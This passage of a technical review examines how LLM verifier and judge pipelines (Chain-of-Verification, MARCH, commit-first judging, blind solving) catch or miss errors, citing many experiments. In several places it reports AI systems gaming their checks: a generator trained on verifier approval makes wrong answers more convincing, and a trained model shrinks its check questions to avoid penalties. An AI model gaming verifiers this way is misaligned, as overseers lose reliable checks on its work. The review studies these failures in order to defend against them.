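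- **Two-step:** one call reads the draft and writes the questions, and another answers them all without the draft.
- **Factored:** each question gets its own call, without the draft or the other questions.
- **Factor+revise:** the same as factored, plus a separate comparison call for each question. In the other variants, the revising call has to notice any conflict by itself.

The experiments used four kinds of task. The easier list task used 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with answers from the public database Wikidata. The harder list task used 55 Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The third task used 418 questions from MultiSpanQA, each with several short answers. The fourth was to write biographies, which an automatic checker scored with FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual facts that Wikipedia supports.

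| | Easier lists (precision) | Harder lists (precision) | MultiSpanQA (F1) | Biographies (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Precision here is the share of the listed names that are right. Moving from the joint variant to the two-step variant, which hides the draft, raised precision by 0.07 on the easier lists and 0.06 on the harder ones. Giving each question its own call then changed precision by −0.04 and +0.01, which could easily be chance with so few questions. So on lists, the improvement over the joint variant comes from hiding the draft, and splitting the questions adds little or nothing. A designer who wants to save calls can reasonably have the model answer all the questions in one call.

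Hiding the draft also accounts for most of the total gain on the harder lists. On the easier lists, asking the questions helped more than hiding the draft, because the joint variant added 0.12 with the draft visible. Asking the questions also seems to have helped more on MultiSpanQA, where the joint variant achieved most of the gain. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not run the two-step variant on MultiSpanQA or the biographies, so those results can't separate the effect of hiding the draft from the effect of splitting the questions.

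On the easier lists, the two-step variant raised precision by cutting the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. If every name in the final list came from the draft, this variant kept 23% of the wrong names and 64% of the right ones, while the joint variant kept 33% and 69%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right names relatively small, but losing about a third of them matters to anyone who wants a complete list.

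On the biographies, the separate comparison made the biggest difference, raising the score from 63.7 to 71.4. Multiplying each score by the average number of facts gives a rough estimate of the supported and unsupported facts in each version: about 9.3 and 7.3 in the drafts, 7.5 and 4.2 with the factored variant, and 8.8 and 3.5 with the comparison calls added. Explicit comparison thus seems to have preserved correct facts as well as removing wrong ones, so it is a poor step to cut to save compute.

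Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the gains to models' greater accuracy on short questions. ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York City, then correctly placed their births in Chicago and Boston when asked about each one. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists for the easier task were right, but Llama correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual names. Part of this gap comes from the task rather than the fresh context, because thinking of people who fit a description is harder than recalling where a named person was born.

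The prompts for the comparing and revising calls introduce the check answers with the words "From another source", although the same model wrote them. This wording may affect the results, because debate experiments by Choi and colleagues showed that a label on an answer can change which answer a model adopts. Dhuliawala and colleagues report no run without the phrase, so how much of the gain comes from it is unknown.

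In the paper's example of the comparison step, the draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, the check question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. The comparison is supposed to report an inconsistency, but both dates are right because secession and annexation were different events. A check question that doesn't test the draft's claim can therefore lead the pipeline to change a true claim.

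The word "factored" came from a slightly earlier paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), in which the model answered questions rather than checking a draft. It broke each question into subquestions, answered these in isolated contexts, and combined the results.

In one test on 1,200 questions, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points when the model used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and by 29.1 points when it wrote and answered subquestions in one context. When it answered the subquestions in separate contexts, accuracy fell by only 9.2 points. Without any suggestion, accuracy was lower with separate contexts (81.8%) than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (86.0%).

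### Training a model against a blind checker

Chain-of-Verification uses extra calls to repair an answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, used a similar check to train the model that writes the answers. The setting is question answering from retrieved documents, and one model plays three roles under different prompts:

- **The solver** reads the question and the documents and writes an answer.
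- **The proposer** reads the solver's answer and, for each important number in it, writes a question to which that number is the answer.
- **The checker** reads the proposer's questions and the documents, but neither the solver's answer nor the numbers that the proposer recorded.

The checker answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts. If aᵢ is the number in the solver's answer and âᵢ is the checker's number for the same question, the reward is:

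R = 0 if aᵢ = âᵢ for every question, and −1 otherwise

One mismatch therefore lowers the reward as much as ten do. Training adjusts the model to earn a higher reward both as solver and as checker. No human supplies the right answers, so the reward measures whether the two agree, not whether they are correct. Because the checker can't see the solver's answer, the easiest way for them to agree is for both to read the documents correctly, but a shared misreading also earns the full reward.

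Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on biomedical and general data. Its average score on a group of tests for unsupported statements rose from 55.2% to 74.9% with the biomedical data and 75.2% with the general data. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a source document supports the whole answer, its score rose from 57.1% to 85.2% with the biomedical data and 80.1% with the general data. These figures are somewhat inflated because they chose which saved version of the model to report using its average score on the evaluation benchmarks.

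The checker never sees the draft in any of their ablations (runs that change one part of the method), so the results show that training against this kind of check can work, but not how much of the gain comes from hiding the draft. The anchoring experiments suggest that a checker that could see the draft would approve more errors and so give a worse training signal, but nobody has tested this directly.

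In the reward ablations, all-or-nothing scoring averaged 61.3% over seven tests, against 55.5% for a penalty proportional to the share of mismatches. But in another pair of runs, changing the rewards from −1 and 0 to 0 and 1 lowered the average from 59.1% to 50.4%. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which answers score higher, so such a large drop suggests that the results depend heavily on details of the training.

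The number of check questions also fell during training. An answer with fewer checked numbers has fewer chances of being penalized. Requiring a minimum number of questions, for example three, largely stopped the decline. A pipeline can have the same problem without any training, since a planning call that asks two easy questions will find few errors, so the number of questions per draft is worth logging.

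One of Li and colleagues' worked cases shows how much can go unchecked. The solver described a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe in seven points, and the proposer wrote five questions, all about percentages. None tested the statement that the drug levodopa doesn't help these patients. Two questions asked for the ends of the solver's range for hallucinations, 52% to 59%. The checker confirmed both numbers, but it found them in different documents describing different groups of patients, and no question tested whether they belonged together as a range.

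### Questions that contain the claim

A yes/no check question such as "Did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910?" repeats the draft's error in the fresh context. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared yes/no questions with open questions on the harder lists. In the joint variant, where the draft was already visible, both kinds gave a precision of 0.15. In the factored variant, open questions gave 0.22 and yes/no questions 0.19. This is consistent with the idea that yes/no questions anchor the verifier to the draft's answer, though the difference is small for a sample of 55 questions.

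In their examples, ChatGPT correctly answered July 29, 1957 when asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, but in the same reply gave his birthplace as a hospital in Washington.

Newer evidence shows that leading wording can also push models towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rewording neutral either-or questions in English as yes/no questions increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal choices such as a cat's name. Compared with a neutral question, ending with "right?" made 35 models agree significantly less and 8 significantly more. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement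 rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 models.

Parikh's questions have no right answers, so they don't measure errors in fact-checking. But the results suggest that a designer can't correct for a leading question by assuming it always biases answers in the same direction, so it is safer to leave the claim out.

A check question can contain the claim under test even when it isn't a yes/no question. "What did Marie Curie's 1910 Nobel Prize honour?" includes the draft's wrong date. The verifier will probably answer that the prize honoured the discovery of polonium and radium, which agrees with the draft but leaves the year unchecked. A program can search each question for the value under test, here "1910", and send any question that contains it back to the planning call. It won't catch the same assumption in other words, such as "the prize she won the year before her second visit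 to Stockholm".

A check question that leaves out too much context may be impossible to answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original context, and then repeated them instead of fixing them. To prevent this, the proposer prompt in *MARCH* includes an example about a bar exam in Beijing, in which a question about the number of candidates must include the city as well as the year.

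Some current systems show the verifier the claim, accepting the risk of anchoring it, so that the check can be more precise. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents for long research tasks, withholds the generator's working history from the verifier but provides the claim, its supporting evidence and the requirement it has to meet. The reasoning is that a verifier that redoes the whole task can introduce a new chain of errors, while testing one stated claim is easier and gives the main agent something specific to fix. This approach seems reasonable when the evidence can settle the claim, but showing the claim is riskier when the verifier has only its memory to rely on.

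### Errors that lie between the claims

Suppose the biography contains the sentence "After her second Nobel Prize, Curie took over her late husband's teaching post at the Sorbonne." Both events happened, so asking about each one separately won't reveal the error. The sentence is wrong because she took over the post in 1906, five years before the prize, and neither question checks the order.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from errors of this kind. They took summaries of books and television episodes, broke them into events, and had a model retell the events in a false order without inventing any. They measured how well checkers could tell the faithful summaries from the false ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which checks one fact at a time, scored 50.5 with GPT-4o-mini. The same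 model did better when it checked the whole text at once, but still scored only 64.2.

A false combination can also arise when two people share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives an example in which a model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure. A Wikipedia page supports each claim, so checking them one by one gives the biography a perfect score. When human annotators checked all the facts about one apparent person against a single person's page, two open models scored 8% to 16% lower than they did under claim-by-claim checking.

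A verifier sometimes does better when it checks claims separately. *When Verification Fails* (2026) reports that verifiers accept a complex claim when the evidence supports its most prominent part, and miss a contradiction in a less prominent one. Splitting the claim forces the verifier to check each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when each part comes with its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable, but can otherwise make no difference or do harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, also describes the evidence on splitting as mixed.

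A practical solution is to include questions about the links between claims. "Did Marie Curie take over her husband's post before or after her second Nobel Prize?" tests the order of events without revealing what the draft says. Zheng and colleagues' method, which checks both individual facts and the order of events, outperformed existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

Omissions need a separate check. If the biography left out the physics prize, a planning call that turns the draft's statements into questions would produce no question about it. Comparing the draft with the original request can catch the omission.

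### A fresh context adds no knowledge

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested Chain-of-Verification on facts that many models don't know. The researchers asked four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B) for the formula of a molecule, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms, and the space group that describes a crystal's symmetry. The figures below give the share of wrong answers among those that stated a value the grading program could read.

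| | Ordinary answer | After Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Crystal space group | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The last figure is corrected for a grading error. About a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers on formation energy used a typographic minus sign that the grading program misread, which made the method look worse than it was. Even with the correction, Polat and colleagues report no improvement on formation energy, and they conclude that the method does not close the gap on any of the three.

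Polat and colleagues used four calls for each item, to draft, plan, answer and revise. A single call answered all the check questions, as in the two-step variant, and no separate step compared the answers with the draft. Factor+revise, which did best on the 2023 biographies, might have done somewhat better, but it is unlikely to have supplied facts that the model lacked. In Polat and colleagues' study, errors in molecular formulas rose from 0% for well-known compounds to 58% for recently reported ones.

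An outside source made far more difference. When a program checked the formulas against a chemical database and returned the correct value for each error it found, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. Across the three kinds of fact, models fixed 80% to 97% of the errors the program flagged, whereas asking the same model again rarely produced a correction.

Sampling several fresh answers can still reveal that a model is unsure. Polat and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and flagged a formula when the samples disagreed widely. This caught 85% of the wrong formulas, but only 40% of the flagged formulas were wrong. On formation energy, a similar signal flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers. When the models retried flagged answers without being given the reference value, only 46% of the answers became right. Disagreement is therefore a better reason to look a fact up, or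 to withhold it, than to have the model rewrite it from memory.

Agreement between attempts can also mislead. *VeriHarness* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same value in all ten attempts at a task, that value was wrong 34% of the time. The same model made all ten attempts, so it could repeat a mistake even without seeing its other attempts.

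## Making the verifier commit to its own answer first

Factored verification doesn't suit a question with one final answer, such as the divisor problem. There, Qwen3-8B gave up its own correct answer, 11, after reading a draft that said 10. *Commit-first judging* tries to prevent this by making the verifier commit to its own answer before it uses the draft. The pipeline accepts the draft only if the two answers match.

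### Three designs that look alike

Three quite different designs can all include the instruction "solve the problem yourself".

| Design | What the verifier can read while it solves | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | The task and the draft | The verifier's overall opinion of the draft |
| Commit-first in one call | The task and the draft | Whether the draft matches the answer the verifier wrote down first |
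| Blind solving | The task only | Whether the draft matches the verifier's answer |

In the recompute design, nothing enforces the instruction. The verifier may skip the calculation, or work out 11 and still approve the draft's 10.

A single call can require the verifier to write its own answer on a machine-readable line, such as "My answer: 11", before it compares anything. This ties the verdict to the verifier's calculation. But the draft is in the context from the start, so telling the verifier not to use it yet doesn't stop it from affecting what the verifier writes.

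In *blind solving*, the verifier receives only the problem, not the draft. A few lines of code then compare its answer, 11, with the draft's, 10.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried an early form of this idea in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 compared two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, reading each pair in both orders, which gave 20 judgements. With the default prompt, it called a wrong answer correct 14 times. When the prompt told it to answer the question itself before grading, it did so 6 times, and it often made the same mistake as the answer it was grading. When it answered in a separate call and then received its own answer as a reference, it did so 3 times.

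Ten questions are too few to show that 3 is really better than 6. The reference design also differs from blind solving because GPT-4 still read both answers and gave the verdict itself.

### From 72% to 1%

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested all three designs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B as the verifier. The drafts were unusually hard for a verifier to judge. The generator had to answer with almost no working, so only about 20% of its answers to the full test set were right. Training that rewarded it for the verifier's approval had also made its wrong answers more convincing.

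| Design | Share of wrong drafts accepted | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Score the draft | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Recompute | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commit-first, draft in view | 1.2% | 128 |
| Blind solving | 1.0% | 1,319 |

About 90 of the 128 drafts were wrong, so a false-positive rate of 1.2% means roughly one wrong draft was accepted. Blind solving also accepted 97% of the right drafts, so its discrimination was 96 points, compared with 6 points for scoring the draft. Commit-first judging also worked for a second verifier, Llama-3.1-8B, raising its discrimination from 8 points to 91, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

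Zhou concludes that what matters is whether the verifier commits to its own answer, not whether it can see the draft. The recompute result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The ordinary scoring prompt called for only a short structured reply of at most 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), containing a score for the answer, a score for the reasoning and an explanation. The recompute design added its instruction to that prompt. If the verifier filled in the fields in that order, it gave its scores before writing any working and may never have solved the problem.

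Some of the fall from 71.9% to 1.2% may therefore come from getting the verifier to solve the problem, rather than from preventing the draft from influencing its solution. A fairer test would give the verifier the same room to work through the problem under the recompute prompt. Either way, a designer should not rely on the recompute instruction. The uncertainty matters more for deciding whether the draft can safely stay in the verifier's context.

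The same doubt applies to a comparison in which Qwen3-4B judged the same drafts in two ways. The drafts came from a different generator, Gemma-3-12B, which had learned in two training runs to write answers that its own verifier accepted. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the resulting wrong answers when it scored them, but only 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the problems without seeing the drafts. But for the blind solving, Zhou turned on the model's reasoning and allowed it 2,048 tokens.

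Blind solving also worked as a training signal. When Zhou rewarded the generator for matching the blind solver's answers, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three training runs. This stopped the generator from learning to fool the verifier, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same. Replacing the scoring verifier with one from another model family had not stopped the generator from learning to fool it, because verifiers from other families also accepted the wrong answers.

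### An upper limit on false positives

Matching against an independent answer puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate. Let A be the draft's answer and S the verifier's own. The pipeline accepts the draft only when S = A. If A is wrong and S equals it, S must be wrong too. Therefore:

P(accept | draft wrong) = P(S = A | draft wrong) ≤ P(S wrong | draft wrong)

If the draft had no influence on S, the last term is just how often the verifier fails on those problems when it works alone:

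false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

Zhou calls this the independence bound. Solve accuracy here means accuracy on the problems where the draft is wrong.

The actual false-positive rate is often far below the ceiling, because the verifier accepts a wrong draft only when it reaches the same wrong answer. If it gets 7% of these problems wrong and one in five of its wrong answers matches the draft's, it accepts 1.4% of the wrong drafts. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so the verifier's wrong answers always match the draft's and the false-positive rate reaches the ceiling.

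When each problem has a single right answer, the verifier's solve accuracy also determines its true-positive rate. A verifier that solves 70% of the problems with correct drafts will wrongly reject the other 30% of those drafts.

The bound also works as a test for anchoring. If a verifier that is supposed to solve and then compare accepts more wrong drafts than its solve accuracy allows, its answers can't be independent of the drafts. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the test problems alone, which puts the ceiling at 0.07. With the recompute instruction its false-positive rate was 0.719, so the excess Δ is:

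Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649

Zhou converts this excess into an amount of information. Mutual information measures how much the draft reveals about the verifier's answer to someone who already knows the question. It is zero if the two are independent. The proof has three steps:

1. Compare how the verifier's answers are distributed when it sees a particular draft with how they are distributed on average over the drafts it might see. The excess Δ can't be larger than the average distance between these distributions. (The distance is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of answers.)
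2. Pinsker's inequality states that the information-theoretic divergence between two distributions is at least twice the square of that distance. Averaged over questions and drafts, this divergence is the mutual information.
3. The average of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its average, so the mutual information is at least 2Δ².

For the recompute result, 2 × 0.649² is 0.84 nats. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives 1.2 bits, slightly more information than one yes/no answer can carry.

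As Zhou notes, this figure assumes that the verifier solved the problem and then compared its answer with the draft's. If it only judged whether the draft looked right, there was no separate answer for the draft to influence. The 71.9% would still be a terrible false-positive rate, but it would not measure a leak of 1.2 bits.

Zhou gives the 93% for the test problems as a whole, and the verifier may do worse on problems where the draft is wrong, which are probably harder. The difference can't be large here. About 70% of the 128 drafts were wrong. Assuming the 93% also holds for this subset of 128, even if all the verifier's failures fell on the problems with wrong drafts, its failure rate there would be 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%. The excess would still be about 0.62, and the information at least 1.1 bits.

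The distinction matters much more when the generator is good. Suppose the generator gets 95 of 100 problems right and the verifier solves 93. The five problems the generator gets wrong could all be among the seven the verifier can't solve. The verifier's solve accuracy on the wrong drafts would then be zero, and the bound would allow a false-positive rate of 100% despite the verifier's overall solve accuracy of 93%.

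The test also can't rule out copying when the verifier stays within the ceiling. A verifier that solves half of the problems whose drafts are wrong has a ceiling of 50%, so it could copy many of the drafts' mistakes without exceeding it.

### When the verifier commits to a wrong answer

Commit-first judging is rare in off-the-shelf tools. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 27 default judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks, including DeepEval, LangChain and MLflow. Three dealt with subjective tasks, where an answer fixed in advance has no clear meaning. None of the other 24 used commit-first judging. Nine used the recompute design, and a shared typo shows that all nine descend from the same prompt. Thirteen gave the judge a reference answer but left the verdict to the judge. Gozel is founding a company that assesses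 automated evaluators and so has an interest in finding faults in them, but anyone can check the census because it covers public software.

Gozel then tested what commit-first judging does when a pipeline repeatedly selects for high scores. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs, and the best-scoring ones became the starting point for further attempts. Half of each score came from tests available to the selection process and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests, which had no effect on selection, measured whether the programs were correct. Gozel counted a program as wrongly endorsed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

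In the commit-first version, the judge solved each task once, before any scoring began, and the pipeline compared every program with that solution. This was blind solving because the judge's answer could not depend on any of the programs, whereas Zhou's commit-first verifier could see the draft. Gozel ran each version twice.

| Task | Wrongly endorsed, ordinary judge | Wrongly endorsed, commit-first | Judge's own solutions that were right |
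|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | 1 of 3 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | 0 of 3 |

In the interval task, a program has to join ranges that overlap or touch. The ranges 1–2 and 2–3 should become 1–3, but 1–2 and 3–4 should stay apart. The winning program joined both pairs. The ordinary judge found the faulty condition, described exactly what it did, and gave that behavior as a reason for a perfect score. With a correct solution as the standard, a judge endorsed no faulty programs.

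For the duration task, the judge committed to a program that accepted badly formed input it should have rejected. That program passed two thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the candidates also ended up passing exactly two thirds, while the evaluator gave an average score of 0.99. In the other run, they recovered to 96%. Gozel therefore argues that committing first anchors the judge to its own answer instead of the draft, which can lock in the judge's mistake but doesn't always.

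Claude Sonnet 5 solved two further tasks from the start, so they had no wrongly endorsed programs under either version. The evidence therefore comes only from the first two tasks, which were small and had two runs each.

#### Measuring solve accuracy in advance

For the last column of the table, Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times and ran the solutions against the hidden tests. This took 12 calls per judge and cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku solved the interval task all three times. In a single run as an ordinary judge, it wrongly endorsed only 4 of 96 programs on that task. Model size was a poor predictor of which judge could be trusted there.

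The probe is a good idea, but Gozel somewhat overstates how well it predicted the results. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task only once in three attempts, yet commit-first judging worked perfectly in both runs. Each run used a single committed solution for all 96 programs, so the result depended on which solution the judge wrote. Gozel recorded one of the two solutions, and it was correct. The other run began before Gozel kept such records, but its result suggests its solution was correct too. If the judge's true success rate was one in three, it would commit to a correct solution in both runs only one time in nine.

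Three attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. A majority vote among several solutions might not help either. At a success rate of one in three, at least two of three solutions would be right only 26% of the time, so if the wrong solutions tend to share a mistake, voting would make the committed answer less likely to be right.

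A more useful test, based on the bound, would have the verifier solve problems with known answers that the generator got wrong, without seeing the generator's drafts. If it solves 50 out of 50, its failure rate on such problems is probably below about 6%.

#### How a wrong commitment affects the verdicts

A verifier that has committed to a wrong answer can look too strict or too lenient. When it checks a single draft, it rejects a correct answer and accepts only an answer with the same mistake. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) gave judges deliberately wrong reference answers and found that the judges were mostly too strict, accepting few wrong answers but rejecting a very large share of the right ones. If the pipeline keeps generating drafts until one passes, however, the drafts that survive are those that share the verifier's mistake, which is how the duration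 task went wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues also compared judges with and without a reference answer that the judges had written themselves. They measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, had to choose the more correct of two answers.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it answered correctly itself | Questions it answered wrongly itself |
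|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A human expert's answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A judge's own reference answer helped a great deal on questions the judge could answer. It did not help on the others, where the drop from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error. These judges saw the drafts and the reference together, so this doesn't test blind solving, but the benefit again depended on solve accuracy.

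If a checked answer exists, it is a better standard than one the verifier writes. When grading one answer at a time, the small model Qwen2.5-7B using human references agreed more closely with human graders (0.63) than GPT-4o did using references it wrote itself (0.52).

Model-written references need checking before anyone relies on them. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers for mathematics and reasoning in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, were wrong or inconsistent. One used the right formula for the area of a triangle but made an arithmetic error and got 0 instead of 3, so a pipeline that committed to this answer would reject every correct draft.

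Zhou's programming results show the same dependence. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and Qwen3 verifiers of different sizes chose among them. The figures are the verifier's approval rate for its chosen programs minus the share that passed hidden tests, in percentage points.

| Verifier | Ordinary judging | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 |
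| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 |

Committing to an answer first made the smallest verifier worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Zhou reports that it helped every larger verifier, but gives figures for both versions only for the 8B model. Most verifiers in this test committed to a sketch of the algorithm. Requiring a complete program instead gave similar figures, so the form of the commitment does not explain why the smallest verifier did badly.

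### A test in which committing first did not help

Zhang and Shrestha's commit-first prompt did not help reviewers keep their correct answers when the generator was wrong. They kept 55% of them, against 61% with the ordinary prompt. The generator's full solution stayed in the reviewer's context throughout. The table shows the results for each pairing, with 500 questions in each. The accuracy columns give the difference, in percentage points, between the accuracy of the final answers and that of the pair's stronger model working alone.

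| Reviewer and generator | Right answers kept, ordinary | Right answers kept, commit-first | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, commit-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | 157 | 143 | −6.8 | −9.2 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B | 3 | 4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Knowledge: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B | 79 | 69 | −7.8 | −5.4 |
| Knowledge: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | 17 | 15 | +2.0 | +2.2 |

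Final accuracy rose slightly with the commit-first prompt in three of the four pairings, but the prompt failed to protect the reviewer's correct answers, which was its purpose. This seems to conflict with Zhou's result, which still needs to be reconciled with it: Zhou's verifier wrote the correct answer 97% of the time, even though a wrong draft was usually in view.

One difference is the rule for accepting a draft. Zhou's pipeline accepted only an exact match, while Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers compared the two answers and then gave whichever final answer they thought was right. This let reviewers abandon a right answer they had committed to, but they almost never did. When their committed answer was right and the generator's was wrong, their final answer was right on 143 of 144 questions, so a matching rule would have prevented only one error.

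The reviewers had already lost their correct answers when they wrote the commitment. On the knowledge questions, the committed answer matched the reviewer's solo answer only about two thirds of the time. Across the four pairings, 479 committed answers differed from the solo answer, and 270 of those matched the generator's answer. The draft had changed what the reviewers committed to, even though they had been told not to use it yet.

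Weak enforcement explains part of the result in mathematics. The reviewers wrote a committed answer on only 211 of the 500 questions in one pairing and 310 in the other. Zhou required an answer that a program could read. But weak enforcement can't explain the knowledge results, because there the committed answers had moved towards the draft.

The difficulty of the questions probably matters more. Zhou's verifier could solve nearly all the school problems. On Zhang and Shrestha's full question sets, Qwen3-8B alone was right on about 81% of the mathematics questions and 64% of the knowledge questions. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) supports this explanation in a different setting, where users push back against a model's answer. It covers 103,939 replies from eight models and reports that models that can solve a hard problem rarely give up their answer. Most of those that gave way could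 not reliably solve it. Zhang and Shrestha counted only questions that the reviewer had answered correctly alone, but one correct attempt doesn't show that it could answer the question reliably.

The drafts also differed in how much working they showed. Zhou's generator gave almost none, whereas Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers read full solutions, from which they could copy a faulty step as well as an answer. No experiment has varied the difficulty and the amount of working separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

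The evidence for leaving the draft in view therefore comes from two verifiers on easy problems, while the evidence against it comes from harder problems. Blind solving avoids the risk because the verifier works out its answer without seeing the draft. It needs no more calls than an ordinary review, and its prompt is shorter without the draft. There is little reason to prefer the one-call version unless the verifier needs something in the draft to understand the task.

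### When the two answers differ

Under a strict matching rule, the pipeline rejects every draft whose answer differs from the verifier's. If the verifier is weaker than the generator, most rejections will be mistakes. Suppose the generator gets 95 of 100 problems right. The verifier solves 76 of those 95, and makes the same mistake as the generator on one of the other five problems. The pipeline then rejects 23 drafts, 19 of which are right. That may be acceptable if rejections do little harm, but disagreement would be a poor reason to replace the generator's answer with the verifier's.

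A third call can also read both answers and choose one. Zhang and Shrestha gave each reviewer the solution it had written alone and the generator's solution, without saying who wrote which, and asked which was right. They ran each question with the solutions in both orders.

| | After ordinary review | With both solutions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer was right alone: final answer right | 42% | 77% and 79% |
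| Only the generator was right alone: final answer right | 86% | 60% and 53% |

The reviewers returned to many of their own right answers, but also to many of their own wrong ones. On these disputed questions, the third call did 1 to 2 points better than the stronger model alone when the stronger model was the reviewer, but worse than ordinary review when the weaker model was.

Zhang and Shrestha got better results from a small statistical program that chose between the two solo answers using features such as their length and the probabilities the models had assigned to their words. The program made no third model call, but it needs training on questions with known answers. A simpler rule that always took the answer with the higher average word probability did worse than the stronger model alone.

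### When checking is easier than solving

Re-solving a problem gives up any advantage that checking has over solving. A verifier that can't find the factors of 8,051 may still easily confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If it has to solve the problem without seeing the answer, it will reject the correct factors whenever its own search fails. The same applies to puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test against the rules. For such tasks, the verifier should see the answer, and a program should do the test if possible.

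*ODSA* (2026) describes a verifier prompt that is meant to combine both methods. The verifier receives the problem and the final answer, but no working. It must assume that the answer is wrong, substitute it back into the problem's conditions, look for counterexamples and test extreme cases. The verifier solves the problem itself to confirm the answer only if the answer passes these checks. Because it never sees the working, it can't copy a faulty list from it, as the reviewer did in the divisor problem. But it can still see the proposed answer while solving the problem, so its solution is not independent. To get both kinds of evidence, a pipeline can run the blind solution in a separate call.

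*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) also favours checks aimed at the particular answer, because a verifier that just writes another fluent solution can overturn a correct one. It recommends recording whether the verifier found a concrete inconsistency and whether the final answer changed. If the answer changed but the verifier found no inconsistency, it may have substituted its own attempt instead of checking the original.

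Matching also needs answers that a program can compare. Treating 1/2 and 0.5 as the same is easy, but some questions have several right answers. If the task is to name a prime between 20 and 30, a verifier that commits to 23 will reject a draft that gives 29. Two correct programs can differ on every line, so the pipeline has to run them and compare what they do. An essay or a summary usually has no answer to match.

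The verifier could instead commit to something other than an answer, such as a list of criteria or evidence. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested one version of this on 24,000 judgements in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 predicted which of two open-ended answers people preferred. One call read the answers and recorded evidence about them, and the next call had to choose using only that record. Agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than when a single call recorded the evidence and then chose with the answers still in view. Swapping the order of the answers also changed the verdict more often, by 8 to 10 points. These results show that a judge of open-ended work does worse when it has only its own notes and not the work itself. They don't test blind solving, because the first call had read the drafts, and they don't rule out having the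 verifier write criteria before it sees any draft.

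## Reviewing finished work in a new session

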